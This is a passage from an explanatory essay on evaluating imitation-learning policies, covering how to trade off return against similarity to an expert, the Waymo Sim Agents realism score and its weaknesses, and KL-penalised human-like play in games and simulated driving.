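A policy with a high return and a low similarity may be exploiting the reward or improving on the expert, or the similarity measure may be unsuitable. The scores alone cannot distinguish these explanations, so someone has to watch the rollouts, preferably including a random sample to show what the policy usually does.

Reviewing every test scenario by hand would be slow. Ahmadi and colleagues cite an earlier finding that ranking one traffic simulation can take a person more than 40 seconds. At 40 seconds each, reviewing 10,000 scenarios would take about 111 hours, but reviewing only the 200 with the largest gap between return and similarity would take just over two hours.

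Human judgements can also help validate an automatic measure. Kohler and colleagues used the time and memory a policy needs as substitutes for human ratings of how understandable it is, partly because user studies take time and raise ethical issues. They checked that these substitutes led to conclusions similar to those of earlier user studies. Someone evaluating imitation could likewise collect human ratings for a small sample of rollouts, and use the similarity measure on the rest only if it agrees with those ratings.

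### Four ways to choose between policies

The walking example shows how much the choice of rule matters. Policy A mostly walks like the expert, and policy B always hops. With similarity defined as 1 minus the total variation distance, A scores 0.9 on both return and similarity, while B scores 1.2 on return and 0 on similarity.

| Rule | Choice between A and B | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|
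| Weighted sum | B if return's weight exceeds 0.75, otherwise A | Extra return can make up for any loss of similarity, at a fixed rate |
| Similarity of at least 0.8, then highest return | A | A similarity of 0.8 is close enough, and anything lower is unacceptable |
| Return of at least 1, then highest similarity | B | Matching the expert's return is essential |
| Plot of undominated policies | Both remain | More return and more similarity are always better |
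| Separate reporting | No choice | Readers know what matters for their purpose |

With a weight of w on return, the weighted sum is

w · return + (1 − w) · similarity

Policy A scores 0.9 whatever the weight w on return, and B scores 1.2w, so B scores higher than A once w exceeds 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. If the evaluator caps return at the expert's level, B scores w and ranks above A only when w exceeds 0.9. A cap makes sense if exceeding the expert's return has no value.

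The weights also depend on the reference policies. If the random policy earned 0.5 points per step instead of 0, the normalised returns of A and B would be 0.8 and 1.4. B would then score higher at any weight above 0.6, although neither policy had changed. A weighted sum is therefore hard to justify unless both quantities share a unit, such as money. Gavenski and colleagues leave open whether and how imitation metrics can be combined to rank methods.

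Setting a minimum on one measure avoids this trade-off, but the result depends on which measure has the minimum and how high it is. A minimum return of 0.85 would select A, while a minimum of 1 would select B, which doesn't resemble the expert at all. For the walker with the drinks, the minimum belongs on similarity, because the demonstrations are the only evidence of how to avoid a spill. A small measurement error can also move a policy above or below the minimum, so the evaluator might require the whole confidence interval to lie above it.

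A policy is undominated if no other candidate is at least as good on both measures and better on one. Suppose policy C walks for half its steps, hops for five twelfths and lies on the ground for one twelfth. Its return is 1.0 and its similarity is 0.5, so A, B and C are all undominated. No weighted sum selects C, because it beats A only at weights above 0.8 and B only at weights below 0.71, but the plot shows it as a possible compromise. Capping return at the expert's gives B and C the same return of 1, so C dominates B because it is more similar to the expert.

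Reporting return and similarity separately makes the fewest assumptions and is the best default for a published comparison, since readers may have different aims. Someone who has to pick one policy still needs a rule, and a minimum is usually the easiest to explain. Gavenski and colleagues suggest adding a success rate to measures of reward and distance, which would show whether a policy with a middling return is slow or often fails.

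### The Waymo realism score

Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, runs a public benchmark that combines several kinds of similarity in one score. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert et al., 2023) introduced it to compare simulators of cars, cyclists and pedestrians. Each simulator is given about one second of recorded traffic and produces 32 possible versions of the next eight seconds. The score measures how probable the recorded continuation is under those 32 versions.

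The original version used nine features, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and departures from the road. For each road user, the benchmark pools a feature's values from all 32 rollouts into a histogram. If q(xₜ) is the share of simulated values in the same bin as the recorded value at step t, the feature's likelihood is

m = exp[(1/T) Σₜ ln q(xₜ)]

This is the geometric mean of the shares over the T recorded steps. The realism score for a scenario is a weighted average of the features' likelihoods:

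realism = Σⱼ wⱼ · mⱼ

Suppose a recorded car drives slowly for four seconds and fast for four. A simulator that always copies this recording has half its speeds in each of two bins, so its likelihood for speed is 0.5. A simulator that drives slowly 80% of the time and fast otherwise has a likelihood of √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. Even a perfect copy scores less than 1, because the histogram ignores when each speed occurred. Montali and colleagues chose this design so that simulated drivers would not have to repeat every action at the recorded moment. But a car that drives fast first and slowly afterwards also scores 0.5 for speed.

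In the 2023 results, 32 copies of the recording scored 0.722 and an agent that moved at random scored 0.155. The best submission, MVTE, scored 0.645, or 0.86 on a scale where the random agent is 0 and the copies are 1. The copies are a stricter reference than separate human drives would be, because different people would drive differently from the same starting point. Even a simulator that reproduced human driving perfectly would therefore usually score below 0.722.

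MVTE's cars were on average 3.86 metres from their recorded positions. MTR+++, another submission, had an average error of 2.13 metres but a realism score of 0.608. The choice of similarity measure changes the ranking here as well, because a simulator may drive plausibly without following the recorded path. The official ranking uses realism first and a displacement error only to break ties, according to *The 2nd Place Solution for 2023 Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (2023). Exact ties are unlikely when teams report four decimal places, so displacement has almost no influence on the ranking.

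### Safe driving and realistic driving

Montali and colleagues gave collisions and road departures twice the weight of other features, so together they made up about 36% of the total. In a later version they make up 50%, as Cornelisse points out in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. She added false collisions to copies of the recordings to test how the score responds. One collision in each of the 32 rollouts lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57, so the policy lost the whole 25% that depends on collisions. Collisions at every step of a single rollout barely changed the score, because the benchmark only records whether a rollout contains a collision.

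Cornelisse also scored an imaginary driver that follows the recorded paths exactly but never collides or leaves the road. It scored 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard, though the comparison is approximate because she used 5,000 training scenarios instead of the official test set. The driver scored low because the metric penalises it for not reproducing the collisions and road departures in the recorded data. In her sample, 4.2% of recorded trajectories included a collision and 16.3% a road departure. She attributes the collisions almost entirely to labelling errors.

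For a policy that will drive a car, avoiding collisions and road departures should take priority over similarity to the expert. Cornelisse recommends treating this as a fixed requirement and measuring human-likeness separately. This approach applies the rule of setting a minimum on one measure, and it avoids rewarding a policy for repeating an expert's mistakes.

A simulator for testing self-driving cars, by contrast, needs other road users who make human mistakes. Montali and colleagues warn that removing collisions excludes real human driving, such as the behaviour of distracted drivers. Similarity should take priority over safety here, provided the recorded mistakes are real and not labelling errors. Collision rates alone would be a poor measure of realism, since parked cars cause no collisions.

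### When the published score becomes a target

Once a benchmark's formula is public, researchers can train on it. Pei, Shi and Shen (2025), in *Advancing Multi-agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, used Waymo's realism score as the reward for a simulator that had first learned by imitation. Their method makes rollouts more likely if they score above 0.77 and less likely if they score below it, and penalizes the simulator for moving away from the imitation model. A final round of imitation training then brings the simulator back towards the recorded driving. The simulator scored 0.7858 and ranked first when they submitted it.

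Ahmadi and colleagues also train on the realism score, but first divide the credit for it among the rollouts. They recalculate the score with each rollout left out in turn. A rollout's reward is the average of these scores minus the score without that rollout. For example, if the scores with the first, second and third rollouts left out are 0.74, 0.76 and 0.75, the average is 0.75 and the rewards are 0.01, −0.01 and 0. The first rollout gets the highest reward because the score is lowest without it. They report state-of-the-art realism for this method.

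Training a simulator on the score may make it more realistic, since the score is based on human driving. But training can also exploit the formula's faults, including its failure to account for timing and its sensitivity to labelling errors, so a high score is weaker evidence of realism if the simulator was trained to raise it. Training on the score does not prove that exploitation occurred, and both methods limit how far the simulator can move from the imitation model. A similarity measure that was not used in training would help to separate gains in realism from exploitation.

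Waymo limits each team to three test submissions every 30 days on its *Sim Agents* page. This makes it harder to tune a simulator to the test set by trial and error, but teams can still train on the public formula with other data.

Waymo has also revised the formula several times, so scores from different versions are not comparable. *Multiverse Transformer* (2023) reports a winning score of 0.5168 in the original competition. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)* page, a later version calculates collisions and road departures more accurately, and the two variants of the same method scored 0.636 and 0.645 under it. The 2024 version changed the feature histograms, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page for that year, and the 2025 version added traffic light violations. Pei and colleagues' 0.7858 exceeds the 2023 score of 0.722 for exact copies only because the scale changed. Waymo's *Challenges*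 page lists no formal competition for 2026, though the leaderboards remain open.

### Human-like play in games

Game-playing programs can combine strength with resemblance to people during play, while researchers still report the two separately. A program with KL-regularised search chooses the probabilities π(a) of its moves to maximise

Σ π(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where Q(a) is the estimated chance of winning after move a, and τ(a) is the probability of that move according to an imitation policy trained on human games. The weight λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from human choices. The best probabilities are

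π(a) = τ(a) · exp[Q(a)/λ] / Z

where Z is a constant that makes them add to 1. A move that people never play keeps a probability of 0, however strong it is.

Suppose people choose among three moves with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the moves give winning chances of 50%, 55% and 60%. With λ = 0.1, the program plays them 44%, 36% and 20% of the time, which raises its average chance of winning from 52.5% to 53.8%. Its most likely move is still the most popular human move, so it still predicts human choices correctly 60% of the time. With λ = 0.01, the program plays the third move 98% of the time. Its chance of winning rises to 59.9%, but its most likely move now matches only 10% of human choices. Reporting strength beside prediction accuracy shows that the first setting improves play without reducing accuracy, while the second improves play further but predicts human choices much less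 accurately.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites Jacob and colleagues' finding that search with a KL penalty recovers human-like play in several games. It also cites programs for Diplomacy, a board game of alliances, that used a similar penalty in both training and search and coordinated better with human partners.

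### The same idea in driving

Cornelisse and colleagues applied the penalty to simulated driving. Their policies learned by self-play, in which copies of one policy control all the road users. The reward was 1 for reaching a destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A behavioural clone of human drivers served as the reference τ, and training minimised

PPO loss + λ · average KL(τ ‖ π)

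over the situations that the policy itself encountered. The order of τ and π is the reverse of the order in the search formula, and this changes what the penalty discourages. In the obstacle example, a policy that always goes left has an infinite KL(τ ‖ π), because it never does what people do half the time. Its KL(π ‖ τ) is only ln 2, or 0.69, because everything it does is something people do.

The researchers tested the policies among recorded human drivers in 10,000 new scenarios and reported task performance separately from realism, which they measured with the Waymo score. SMART, the imitation method in the comparison, learned from the full Waymo training set.

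| Policy | Human data | Route completed | At-fault collisions | Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without the penalty | none | 100.0% | 2.1% | 0.680 |
| Self-play with the penalty | 30 minutes | 99.8% | 0.7% | 0.725 |
| SMART | 52 days | 88.5% | 1.6% | 0.755 |

The self-play policies were not trained on the realism score, so it is a more independent check for them than for a simulator trained to raise it. However, the score includes collisions, so it does not measure driving style alone. Other measurements support the conclusion that the penalty made driving more human-like. Policies finished their journeys in an average of 38 steps without the penalty and 64 with it. With the penalty, the average error along the direction of travel fell from 13.33 to 5.56 metres, and the sideways error from 2.39 to 1.27 metres. The unpenalised policies mostly took the right route but drove too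 fast, partly because discounting makes an early arrival worth more.

The recorded drivers could not react to the policy's car, so the test covers only part of what coordination with people requires. On the 200 hardest interactive scenarios, the penalised policies' at-fault collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%, though they still did better than the alternatives.

Self-play with the penalty dominates self-play without it on collisions and realism. Neither the penalised policy nor SMART dominates the other, because SMART is more realistic but causes more collisions. A developer who wants a safe driver could cap the collision rate at 1% and would then choose the penalised policy. A developer who needs realistic traffic for a simulator could require a realism score of at least 0.75 and would then choose SMART.
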